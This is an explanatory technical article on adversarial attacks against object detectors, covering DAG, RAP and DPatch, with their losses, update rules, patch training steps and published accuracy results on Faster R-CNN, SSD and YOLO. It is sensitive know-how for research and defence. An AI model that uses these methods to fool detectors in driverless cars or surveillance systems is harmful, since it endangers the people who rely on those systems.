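# How DAG, UEA and DPatch attack object detectors, and what each attack costs

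## How object detectors work and how an attack is measured

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "dog" or "bus" and a confidence score. Driverless cars, surveillance systems and robots rely on detectors to locate objects. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network's output wrong. The first attacks on deep networks targeted image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) dates these attacks to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014.

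Attacks on detectors soon followed, and three of them shaped much of the later work. DAG (Dense Adversary Generation, 2017) computes a new perturbation, or change to the pixels, for each image. DPatch (2018) trains one small visible patch that the attacker can paste into any image. UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary, 2018) trains a second network to produce perturbations quickly. The effect each attack can have depends on how the target detector produces its bounding boxes.

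### From pixels to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard proposal-based detector, which first proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classifies each region. A stack of convolutional layers, called the backbone, turns the image's pixels into a coarse grid of features. With the VGG-16 backbone, neighbouring grid positions lie 16 pixels apart, so a 1000×600 image yields about 60×40 positions. At every position, a small region proposal network (RPN) takes a 3×3 window of features and evaluates nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the RPN outputs a score for whether an object is there and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object. The RPN therefore produces roughly 20,000 scored boxes for a 1000×600 image.

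Most of the proposals are near-copies of one another. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next remaining box. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Faster R-CNN sets the IoU limit at 0.7 for this step, which leaves about 2,000 proposals, and at test time it passes at most 300 of these to its second stage. That stage pools the features under each proposal to a fixed size, scores them for every class and for "background", and adjusts the box once more. A final round of NMS removes duplicate detections.

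An ablation by Ren and colleagues suggests that the RPN's ranking is less of a weak point than it looks. With a smaller backbone, the detector reached an accuracy of 56.8% (in mAP, a score explained below) using the top 300 proposals, and 51.4% using 300 drawn at random. With only 100 proposals the gap was wider, at 55.1% against 44.6%. An attack that only shuffled the ranking at random would therefore leave a working detector, though an attacker could choose a more damaging order.

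Regression-based detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes for the whole image in one pass. YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015) divides the image into a 7×7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, a confidence for each box, and one set of class probabilities, which makes 98 boxes in all. Training pushes each box's confidence towards its IoU with the true object, or towards zero where there is no object. Multiplying a box's confidence by the class probabilities gives its score for each class. NMS matters less here because the grid already spreads the boxes out, but it still adds 2 to 3 points of mAP.

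Every box YOLO predicts draws on features from the entire image, so a change in one corner can in principle affect every prediction. The region proposal network (RPN) in Faster R-CNN uses a narrower window, about 228 pixels across with VGG-16. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN were harder to attack than one-stage detectors such as YOLOv4. It associates the smaller field of view with this resistance to local changes.

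*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) is the other common regression-based design. It places four or six default boxes, which are similar to anchors, at each position of six feature maps with different resolutions. A 300×300 image gets 8,732 boxes, and SSD predicts class scores and four position offsets for each. It then discards scores below 0.01, applies NMS to each class separately at an IoU threshold of 0.45, and keeps at most 200 detections.

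### Why a detector gives an attacker more to change

A classifier outputs a single label, whereas SSD, for 20 classes plus background, outputs 25 numbers for each of its 8,732 boxes, or 218,300 in total. Even YOLO outputs 1,470. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to explain why an earlier patch that fooled classifiers left Faster R-CNN's detections intact. According to the paper, the detector generates about 20,000 regions for classification. That figure matches the number of anchors the RPN scores, but at most 300 regions reach the classifier itself. The argument still holds, because 300 is many more than one.

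Having many candidate boxes makes an object harder to erase but easier to invent. To erase a dog, an attacker has to suppress every box that fits the dog reasonably well. If the attacker lowers only the best box's score, NMS no longer deletes the next best box as a duplicate, and the dog is still detected. To invent a dog, the attacker needs just one of the thousands of boxes to score high. DAG, which Xie and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), addresses the difficulty of erasing objects by treating every proposal as a separate target with its own true label and searching for one perturbation that makes all the predictions wrong together.

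### Budgets, gradients and what the attacker knows

Write x for the original image, δ for the perturbation and x + δ for the image that the detector receives. A perturbation budget is a ceiling on the size of δ, and three measures of size are in common use:

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that change.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

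L0 can rank two attacks in the opposite order from L2 and L∞. A 300×300 colour image has 90,000 pixels and 270,000 colour values, each between 0 and 255. An attack that moves every value by 2 has an L0 of 90,000, an L∞ of 2 and an L2 of about 1,040. A 40×40 patch, the default size for DPatch, changes only 1,600 pixels, less than 2% of the image. But if it moves each value there by 100, its L∞ is 100 and its L2 about 6,900, both much larger than for the first attack.

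Published budgets are not always directly comparable. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that ε, the usual symbol for an L∞ budget, limits the total change to the image in one attack and the change at each step in another. They also found that a third attack, OSFD, changed pixels by as much as 7 when its ε was 5. They doubt that L∞ reflects how noticeable a change is to people, and add LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

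How does an attacker find a good δ? Training a network means computing how its error, the loss, changes with each weight, and then nudging the weights to reduce it. The attacker holds the weights still and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the true label, and ∇ₓ J contains the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attack raises each pixel value by ε where the slope is positive and lowers it by ε where the slope is negative, so one step uses the whole L∞ budget.

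The slopes hold only near the starting image, however. The basic iterative method, from Kurakin and colleagues, therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the slopes after each:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)))

Clip keeps every value within ε of the original. Yuan and colleagues note that repeated steps usually make the attack stronger but take more computation. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

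The same procedure works on a detector, but with a different loss. Nguyen and colleagues break a detector's training loss into a classification term (whether the class is right), an objectness term (whether an object is present) and a localisation term (whether the box is in the right place). An attacker who raises the sum of the three causes errors without controlling which kind. Working on the objectness term alone can make the detector miss real objects or report ones that aren't there.

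These attacks require a model's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's gradients, architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the output. A grey-box attack falls in between; the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, for example. Attackers who lack the target's gradients commonly rely on transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a model they own and hoping it works on the target. Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack, but they train the patch by back-propagating through a detector they hold, so the training is white-box and the black-box claim depends on transfer to other detectors. None of the three attacks changes the target's weights or training data.

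### Where the change goes, and how often the attacker computes it

An attacker can change the whole image or only an adversarial patch, a small region whose pixels may take any value while the rest of the image stays untouched. The attacker can compute the change separately for each image (an image-dependent attack) or once for all images (a universal attack). These two choices are independent. DAG is a whole-image, image-dependent attack and DPatch is a universal patch, but the other two combinations are also possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single whole-image perturbation that fools classifiers on most pictures, and Winter and colleagues list PhantomSponges as a universal whole-image attack on detectors. An attacker can also optimise a patch for one photograph.

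| Attack | Where the change goes | How often the attacker computes it |
|---|---|---|
| DAG | Whole image | Anew for each image, by repeated gradient steps |
| UEA | Whole image | Anew for each image, by one pass through a network trained beforehand |
| DPatch | One patch | Once for all images |

UEA gives each image its own perturbation, but it is the easiest attack to mistake for a universal one because it requires training only once. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018), Wei, Liang and colleagues train a generator, one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), to produce these perturbations. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the trained generator as fast enough for real-time attacks on video.

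### What counts as success

A detector can miss a real object, report an object that does not exist, give a real object the wrong label, or put the box in the wrong place. Some attacks aim for one of these errors, and others accept any of them. Winter and colleagues class DAG as a mislabelling attack, and UEA and DPatch as attacks with random output. These categories overlap. For example, DAG can choose background as the wrong label, and a dog labelled as background disappears from the output.

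Misplacement is the least familiar outcome. ShiftAttack, a 2024 method that Winter and colleagues describe, raises the confidence of badly fitting boxes until NMS keeps them and deletes the good ones. Whether such a box counts as an error depends on IoU. If the true box and the predicted box are both 100×100 pixels and the prediction sits 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.67. At 40 pixels, the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the second prediction is wrong even if its label is right. It counts as a false detection, and the true object counts as missed.

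Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes these hits and misses in one number. For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections in the test set by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) combines the two into one score per class, and mAP is the mean of these scores. Most early attack papers use PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. Without an attack, Faster R-CNN scores 73.2% on it, SSD 74.3% and YOLO 63.4%.

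VOC 2007 computes AP at eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each level, the evaluator takes the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or beyond, or zero if the detector never reaches that recall. AP is the average of the eleven values, so it can be well above zero even when the detector misses almost every object. Suppose the test set holds 200 dogs and, under attack, the detector finds only one, with its most confident "dog" box. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.005, so the value is 1 at recall 0 and zero at the other ten levels, and AP is 1/11, or 9.09%. If one false detection ranks above the correct one, precision is 1/2 and AP is 4.55%; with two above it, AP is 3.03%.

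The same numbers appear in the DPatch results. On Faster R-CNN under a targeted patch, dog, person and sofa each score 9.09. Under a patch trained on YOLO, car scores 4.55, cow 3.03 and plane 2.27, which is 1/44 as a percentage. Liu and colleagues don't explain these scores, but the 11-point rule accounts for all of them. If the scores come from that rule, each one reflects how high the first correct detection ranked, and the detector found fewer than a tenth of the objects in that class.

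mAP is also calculated in more than one way. Nguyen and colleagues define it as an average over several IoU thresholds, as is usual on COCO, a larger benchmark. In the SSD paper, the 512×512 version of the detector scores 46.5% on COCO at an IoU of 0.5, but 26.8% averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Success rates are also hard to compare, because the definition of success varies between attacks. Winter and colleagues point out that for one attack, an image counts as a success when the chosen object takes the target label at an IoU above 0.3, while another uses an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence cut-off that varies with the detector.

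The confidence threshold also affects mAP, because detections below it are left out of the list. Suppose a class has ten objects and the detector finds all ten without a false alarm, six with scores above 0.5 and four below. With SSD's cut-off of 0.01, AP is 100%. With a cut-off of 0.5, recall stops at 0.6, precision counts as 1 at only seven of the eleven recall levels, and AP falls to 63.6% without any attack. A low cut-off can also hide an attack's effect. If an attack lowers every score from around 0.9 to around 0.3 without changing their order, mAP at a cut-off of 0.01 stays the same, but a system with a cut-off of 0.5 detects nothing.

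## 2017: DAG computes a new perturbation for each image

DAG assigns a wrong label to every proposal that covers an object, then changes the pixels in small steps until the detector misclassifies all of those proposals. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie and colleagues built it for both tasks. A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, so the attack treats each pixel as a separate target, as it does each proposal in detection. The loss and the update are the same for both tasks, which differ mainly in how the attacker picks the targets.

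### A wrong label for every proposal

The targets are t₁ to t_N, and each target tₙ has a true label lₙ. On PASCAL VOC, the label is one of 21 classes (20 kinds of object plus background). The detector gives each target 21 raw scores, called logits, which softmax then converts into probabilities. f(X, tₙ, c) denotes the logit of class c for target tₙ in image X.

DAG chooses wrong labels by randomly shuffling the 21 classes for each image so that no class keeps its place. If the shuffle maps "dog" to "bus", every dog proposal in that image gets "bus" as its wrong label l′ₙ. Proposals on the same dog overlap heavily, and sharing a wrong label keeps them from pushing the same pixels towards different classes. Background is one of the 21 classes, but each object class is mapped to it only one time in twenty, so erasing an object is seldom the goal. DAG does not target proposals on true background.

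The loss adds up the lead of the true label over the wrong one:

L = Σₙ [ f(X, tₙ, lₙ) − f(X, tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

Logits suit this purpose better than probabilities. A probability close to 1 barely changes when the image changes slightly, but the difference between two logits can keep changing at the same rate however confident the detector is.

At each iteration m, DAG goes through four operations:

1. It finds the active set, meaning the targets that the detector still classifies correctly on the current image Xₘ.
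2. For each active target it computes how the wrong label's lead over the true one changes with every pixel value, and adds these gradients together: rₘ = Σ ∇ₓ[ f(Xₘ, tₙ, l′ₙ) − f(Xₘ, tₙ, lₙ) ].
3. It scales the sum so that its largest entry is γ = 0.5: r′ₘ = γ · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞.
4. It adds r′ₘ to the image.

The loop ends when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations (200 for segmentation). DAG adds up all the steps to get the perturbation, then truncates every pixel value to between 0 and 255.

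DAG removes a proposal from the active set as soon as any wrong class scores highest, even if it isn't the class DAG picked at random. The random label therefore only guides the perturbation. The attack on an image can end with its dog proposals classified as a mixture of cats, horses and buses.

DAG also has no perturbation budget. With steps of at most 0.5, no pixel value can change by more than 75 in 150 iterations, but this limit is a by-product of the step size. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, describe DAG as a greedy method that accumulates gradients until it can stop, without minimising the size of the perturbation. Their attack changed street scenes by less than 1 on average, on the 0 to 255 scale, and still caused at least 99% of the pixels to be misclassified. They tested only segmentation, but DAG uses the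 same update for detection, so its perturbations there are probably also larger than necessary.

### One step with two proposals

Suppose the shuffle maps "dog" to "bus", and the image has three pixel values. Proposal A fits the dog well and has logits of 6.0 for dog, 2.0 for bus and 1.0 for cat. Proposal B is off-centre on the same dog and has logits of 3.0 for dog, 1.0 for bus and 3.5 for cat. The detector already classifies B as a cat, so B is inactive and only A contributes to the step.

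Let the slopes of A's bus logit minus its dog logit be (0.04, −0.02, −0.01) for the three pixel values. The largest is 0.04, so DAG multiplies all three by 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 and changes the pixels by (0.5, −0.25, −0.125). A sign-based step of the same L∞ size would have moved each value by 0.5; DAG keeps the proportions of the gradient instead. The dog's lead over the bus in A falls by

0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.125 ≈ 0.026,

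from 4.0 to about 3.97. This looks negligible, but a real image has far more than three pixel values, and their contributions add up.

If DAG had also counted B, whose slopes are (−0.03, 0.04, 0), the sum would be (0.01, 0.02, −0.01) and the scaled step (0.25, 0.5, −0.25). The dog's lead in A would then fall by only 0.0025, a tenth as much as without B, because most of the step would go toward changing a proposal that is already wrong. Ignoring B also has a drawback, since the step computed for A lowers B's bus logit relative to its dog logit by 0.025. If "dog" overtakes "cat" in B, B rejoins the active set at the next iteration.

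### New proposals on the altered image

The attacker needs a list of proposals before the loop can start. Xie and colleagues found that the proposals the RPN produces for the clean image aren't enough. The RPN may propose different boxes for the perturbed image. DAG hasn't attacked those boxes, so the detector may still classify them correctly.

DAG's remedy is to attack many more boxes than the detector would normally use. Raising the IoU threshold of the RPN's non-maximum suppression from 0.70 to 0.90 keeps more near-duplicate boxes, which increases the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Two boxes of 100×100 pixels that differ only by a sideways shift of s pixels have an IoU of (100 − s)/(100 + s), which equals 0.70 at a shift of about 18 pixels and 0.90 at about 5. With the higher threshold, a new box on the altered image is therefore likely to lie within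 a few pixels of one that DAG has already caused the classifier to mislabel, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake on both.

DAG attacks only those of the 3,000 proposals whose IoU with the nearest true object exceeds 0.1 and for which the detector's confidence in that object's class also exceeds 0.1. These limits are loose, so a box that covers a small part of the dog passes if the detector gives "dog" even a modest score. The selection uses the true boxes and labels, which come with a benchmark. An attacker with an unlabelled photograph would have to supply them, for instance by running the detector on the clean image first.

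Xie and colleagues tested the idea by varying the threshold. A higher threshold gave DAG a denser set of targets, which made the perturbation stronger and lowered the detector's accuracy further. It also required more iterations, and therefore more computation.

### Accuracy on VOC 2007

The main test used all 4,952 test images of VOC 2007 and four versions of Faster R-CNN, two with the VGG-16 backbone and two with the smaller ZFNet. In the names below, "07" marks a version trained on VOC 2007 alone, and "0712" marks one trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 together.

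| Detector | mAP, clean images | mAP with the perturbation shuffled | mAP under DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-ZF-07 | 58.70 | 58.33 | 3.61 |
| FR-ZF-0712 | 61.07 | 60.94 | 1.95 |
| FR-VGG-07 | 69.14 | 68.68 | 5.92 |
| FR-VGG-0712 | 72.07 | 71.97 | 3.36 |

An mAP of 1.95 means the detector has lost almost all of its accuracy. If the evaluation followed the eleven-point rule of VOC 2007, a detector would score 1.82 with one correct, top-ranked detection in each of four classes and zero in the other sixteen.

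For the middle column of scores, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, and averaged three trials. Shuffling moves the changes without altering their values, so the L0, L2 and L∞ norms stay the same, which makes this a stricter control than ordinary random noise. No detector lost more than half a point. This rules out the size of the perturbation as the cause of the collapse and shows that the damage depends on where each change falls.

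More training data did not make the models more robust to the attack. Both 0712 models are more accurate than their 07 counterparts before the attack and less accurate after it. Xie and colleagues conclude that networks with more training data are often more sensitive to the attack, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

DAG needed an average of 47.05 iterations for FR-ZF-07 and 41.42 for FR-VGG-07, well below the limit of 150, and fewer than 1% of images failed to converge. DAG converges when the detector misclassifies every proposal in DAG's list. Since FR-VGG-07 keeps an mAP of 5.92, some correct detections must come from boxes outside the list. Denser proposals reduce these detections but don't eliminate them. The paper also states that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have more possible targets. The averages support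 this only in part, because the segmentation network with a VGG backbone took 54.02 iterations, more than either detector, while the one with the smaller AlexNet backbone took 31.78.

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports similar figures for DAG on a newer backbone, using Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and an L∞ budget of 8. Accuracy fell from 50.98% to 3.36% on COCO and from 74.45% to 5.44% on VOC. PGD (projected gradient descent), a general-purpose attack from image classification that repeats small gradient steps within a fixed budget, lowered accuracy to 3.96% and 7.46%. DAG lowered it further on both datasets, but by so little that its separate label for every proposal may matter less than the repeated use of the detector's gradients.

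### Transfer to other models

All of these results are white-box. To see what an attacker could do without the target's gradients, Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on one model and fed the altered images to others. They added two versions of R-FCN, a proposal-based detector with a different second stage, one with a ResNet-50 backbone and the other with ResNet-101. They computed no perturbations on either version. Each row below gives one detector's mAP on clean images, then under perturbations computed on the models named at the top.

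| Detector attacked | Clean images | FR-ZF-07 | FR-ZF-0712 | FR-VGG-07 | FR-VGG-0712 | FR-ZF-0712 + FR-VGG-0712 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR-ZF-07 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 13.14 | 56.41 | 56.09 | 13.15 |
| FR-ZF-0712 | 61.07 | 22.15 | 1.95 | 59.31 | 58.58 | 2.13 |
| FR-VGG-07 | 69.14 | 66.01 | 64.61 | 5.92 | 31.84 | 28.92 |
| FR-VGG-0712 | 72.07 | 69.47 | 68.17 | 48.05 | 3.36 | 4.28 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-50 | 76.40 | 74.01 | 72.29 | 72.84 | 70.55 | 63.93 |
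| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 78.06 | 75.87 | 74.68 | 74.79 | 72.78 | 67.25 |

The perturbations transfer well between models with the same architecture. Those from FR-ZF-07 lowered FR-ZF-0712's score from 61.07 to 22.15. Because the two models share some training data, Xie and colleagues also trained a ZFNet detector on VOC 2012 photographs that were not in FR-ZF-07's training set. Perturbations from this detector lowered FR-ZF-07's score from 58.70 to 30.41, while those from FR-ZF-0712 lowered it to 13.14. Some of the transfer in the table therefore probably comes from the shared photographs, but much of it remains without them.

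Across architectures the effect nearly vanishes. The perturbation that leaves FR-ZF-07 at 3.61 takes FR-VGG-07 only from 69.14 to 66.01.

Knowing the target's backbone seems to help an attacker more than knowing its task. On a separate set of 687 images, FR-VGG-07 scored 68.88 without an attack. Perturbations from a segmentation network with the same VGG backbone lowered the score to 56.33, while those from FR-ZF-07, another detector but with a different backbone, lowered it only to 66.63.

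Adding perturbations together works better than using one. Xie and colleagues suggest that different architectures yield roughly orthogonal perturbations, so one computed for network A hardly affects network B and does not disturb the one computed for B. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since the sum of two perturbations still greatly reduces the accuracy of all four Faster R-CNN models. It also lowers the ResNet-50 version of R-FCN from 76.40 to 63.93, a fall of 12.5 points, compared with 4.1 and 5.9 for the two perturbations separately. A shuffled version of the sum leaves R-FCN at 76.23, so unstructured noise of that size does not explain the fall. However, the sum is larger than either perturbation, so a fair comparison would also need a single perturbation scaled up to the same size.

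The paper's main black-box result adds four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, and lowers the accuracy of R-FCN with ResNet-101 from 80.20 to 64.52. This test used only 110 images, or five or six for each of the 20 classes if each image shows a single kind of object, so a few detections can change a class's score by many points. A more reliable figure comes from the sum of two perturbations in the table, which was tested on all 4,952 images and lowered the same detector's accuracy from 78.06 to 67.25. R-FCN kept at least 80% of its accuracy in both tests, so DAG does far less damage to a detector the attacker doesn't have than to one the attacker does.

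### RAP attacks the region proposal network

DAG attacks the second stage of the detector, where the classifier labels each proposal. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) instead attacked the first stage with RAP (or R-AP), which is meant to stop the RPN from producing usable proposals. They reasoned that most proposal-based detectors contain a standard kind of RPN, so an attack on it should work on many detectors even if the attacker doesn't know their other parts.

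RAP acts on proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and have an objectness score above 0.4. For these it minimises the sum of two losses. Here sⱼ is the score of proposal j, and Δxⱼ, Δyⱼ, Δwⱼ and Δhⱼ are the four numbers with which the RPN shifts and stretches the anchor:

L_label = Σⱼ log sⱼ

L_shape = Σⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ], with τ = 100,000

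Lowering the label loss lowers the scores, so the RPN ranks real objects below background. Lowering the shape loss pushes all four offsets towards a very large value, which moves each box off its object and enlarges it, so any proposal that survives no longer fits.

RAP's update resembles DAG's, but it scales each step to an L2 norm of 30 instead of an L∞ norm of 0.5. RAP runs for up to 210 iterations and stops early if no proposals of the chosen kind remain or if the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) drops below 30 decibels. That limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change in brightness of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

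With these settings, the two losses have very unequal slopes. The slope of log sⱼ with respect to the score's logit is 1 − sⱼ, which is below 0.6 for every proposal that RAP acts on, while the slope of (Δxⱼ − 100,000)² with respect to Δxⱼ is about −200,000. The shape loss therefore determines almost the whole direction of the step, unless the offsets respond to the pixels several hundred thousand times more weakly than the scores do. Li and colleagues did not test the two terms separately in 2018, but they report that every run lasted the full 210 iterations, so the attack never ran out of proposals with scores above 0.4. An attack that mostly displaced boxes and barely lowered their scores would produce the same result.

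They tested RAP on 3,000 images from COCO, with five versions of Faster R-CNN and with R-FCN. They computed a perturbation on each Faster R-CNN model's RPN, and also added all five perturbations together at half strength. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | Clean images | Own RPN's perturbation | Best perturbation from another RPN | Sum of all five, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
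| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 34.8 | 26.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 47.9 | 31.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 55.5 | 41.4 |
| R-FCN | 60.1 | not applicable | 52.0 | 47.0 |

Gaussian noise lowered each detector's score by less than one point. DAG is highly effective against its own RPN and does far more damage than the random choice of proposals in Ren and colleagues' ablation. The deeper ResNet models are somewhat more robust than VGG-16.

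The fourth column gives less support to the idea that the RPN is a common weak point. Every detector in the table has an RPN, yet a perturbation computed on another detector's RPN lowers a detector's score by only 5 to 12 points, compared with 36 to 54 points for one computed on its own. RPNs of the same design still use different backbones and weights, and a perturbation fitted to one does not fit the rest.

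Summing the perturbations strengthens the attack on R-FCN, the only detector here whose RPN the attacker never used, and lowers its score from 60.1 to 47.0. It weakens the attack on the other detectors. The VGG-16 detector scores 5.1 under its own perturbation but 37.5 under the sum, which includes that perturbation at half strength alongside four others. DAG's sums kept each perturbation at full strength and stayed almost as effective against the models used to create them. The halved sum also lowered the scores of two instance segmentation networks, which detect and outline each object, from 61.0 to 45.9 and from 60.3 to 43.6.

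When Zhou and colleagues re-ran RAP on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the detector scored 11.30% on COCO, close to the original 10.5%. On VOC, RAP lowered its score from 74.45% to only 47.46%, while DAG lowered it to 5.44%. They give no reason for the gap between the datasets, but it suggests that RAP's strength depends on the images or the training data, which the original COCO experiments could not reveal.

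RAP, like DAG, computes a new perturbation for each image. *G-UAP* (2019) later extended attacks on RPN-based detectors to universal perturbations.

### Why neither attack carries over directly to a detector without proposals

The two attacks break Faster R-CNN at different stages. DAG makes the classifier mislabel the proposals it receives, while RAP disrupts the proposals themselves without using the classifier. Either attack is enough by itself when the attacker has the gradients. The large number of proposals makes an object hard to erase one box at a time, but it offers little protection against an attack that works on all of them together. The proposals overlap and share features from the same backbone, so a change that causes an error on one box tends to cause errors on neighbouring boxes.

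Regression-based detectors such as SSD and YOLO have no RPN, so they lack both the network that RAP attacks and the list of proposals that DAG lengthens by raising a threshold. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither attack can be applied directly to such detectors, and they report no result for either on VFNet, the one-stage detector in their comparison.

DAG's loss requires only a set of boxes with class scores, so the attack does not need a proposal stage. SSD produces thousands of such boxes, tied to fixed positions in the image, and an attacker could choose targets from them. RAP's losses also have counterparts in YOLO, which predicts a confidence and a position for each box. An attacker with the gradients of a regression-based detector could therefore adapt either attack to it, but would have to choose the targets again.

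An attacker without those gradients has to rely on perturbations transferring from another model. The R-FCN models in DAG's experiments are proposal-based too, so Xie and colleagues did not test transfer to detectors that work without proposals. Later work tested this on SSD300 and found that DAG's perturbations barely affected it. With UEA, Wei and colleagues set out to fix this weakness and to reduce DAG's computing time of 9.3 seconds per image.

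In *TransRPN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), a team that overlaps with RAP's, computed perturbations on an RPN and tried them on three versions of SSD and two of YOLO, using 1,000 COCO images and an L∞ budget of 15. When they used a VGG-16 RPN and a loss that lowers its scores, SSD with the same backbone fell from 41% to 34% and YOLOv3 from 40% to 34%. With a ResNet-50 RPN, the same loss did no more harm to any of the five detectors than random noise. A reworked shape loss, which pushes the offsets away from their true values instead of towards a huge one, did better on the VGG-16 RPN and lowered YOLOv3 to 27%.

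*TransRPN* attributes the weak transfer to targeting the RPN's final outputs, the scores and offsets, because a perturbation aimed at them is likely to overfit to that one network. It instead changes the pixels so that the feature maps inside the VGG-16 RPN model differ as much as possible from those of the clean image. With the same budget, this brought SSD with a VGG-16 backbone down to 6% and YOLOv3 to 5%, although YOLOv3 used a MobileNet backbone and neither detector has an RPN.

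## 2018: DPatch trains one patch for all images

An attacker using DAG or RAP must have the photograph before starting the attack, but one who trains a patch in advance can paste it into pictures made later.

### The classifier patch

The idea came from image classification. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch that makes a classifier answer "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. The patch replaces the pixels under it instead of adding a small change to them. If M is a mask equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and P is the patch, the altered image is

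x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

In each training step they pasted the patch into a new image x at a random location l, with a random transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale. They then adjusted its pixels to raise the probability of the target class ŷ:

P̂ = arg max_P E_{x,t,l} [ log Pr( ŷ | A(P, x, l, t) ) ]

A transforms the patch and pastes it into the image, and E is the average over images, transformations and locations. Averaging makes the patch universal, because a pattern that works against only one background does little to improve the average.

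Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers. For a black-box test, they trained on four classifiers and attacked the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 random images, and the patch fooled the classifiers far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. VGG16 was 97% confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana, but 99% confident that it showed a toaster when the sticker was beside the banana.

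Their explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore predicted that an object detector would label the patch as a toaster, and that the patch would not affect the rest of the image.

Liu and colleagues tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN and found that the detector still recognised every object in the scene. They report this with example photographs and give no mAP. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) treats the failure as general. Like Liu and colleagues, it attributes the failure to the number of candidate boxes that an attack has to defeat.

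That reason is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Brown and colleagues trained their patch on classifiers, so using it on Faster R-CNN was also a transfer attack on a network it wasn't trained on. A better control would be a patch trained through Faster R-CNN with only the classification part of the loss. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of DPatch's effect comes from attacking boxes and labels together, which Liu and colleagues call their key insight, and how much comes from training on a detector.

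### A false annotation with one object in it

DPatch uses the loss that trained the detector in the first place, which covers both labels and boxes. Liu and colleagues give one objective for an untargeted patch, P̂ᵤ, and one for a targeted patch, P̂ₜ:

P̂ᵤ = arg max_P E_{x,s} [ L( A(x, s, P); ŷ, B̂ ) ]

P̂ₜ = arg min_P E_{x,s} [ L( A(x, s, P); yₜ, Bₜ ) ]

Here L is the detector's loss and s is a random shift of the patch within the image. In the first line ŷ and B̂ are the true labels and boxes, so the patch makes the detector as wrong as possible. In the second, yₜ and Bₜ are a label and a box of the attacker's choosing, and the patch makes the detector agree with them. (Liu and colleagues also describe ŷ in the classifier patch's formula as the true label. It is the target label; maximising the probability of the true one would help the classifier.)

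The attacker's chosen box is the patch's own outline. For a 40×40 patch in the top-left corner with the target "person", the annotation is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15]: a position, a width, a height and a class number. The photograph may contain a dog and a bus, but the annotation lists only the patch. Training then repeats four operations:

1. Paste the patch, which starts as random noise, into a training image.
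2. Run the detector and compute its loss against the false annotation.
3. Trace the loss back to the pixels and update only those inside the patch.
4. Move on to the next image with the same patch.

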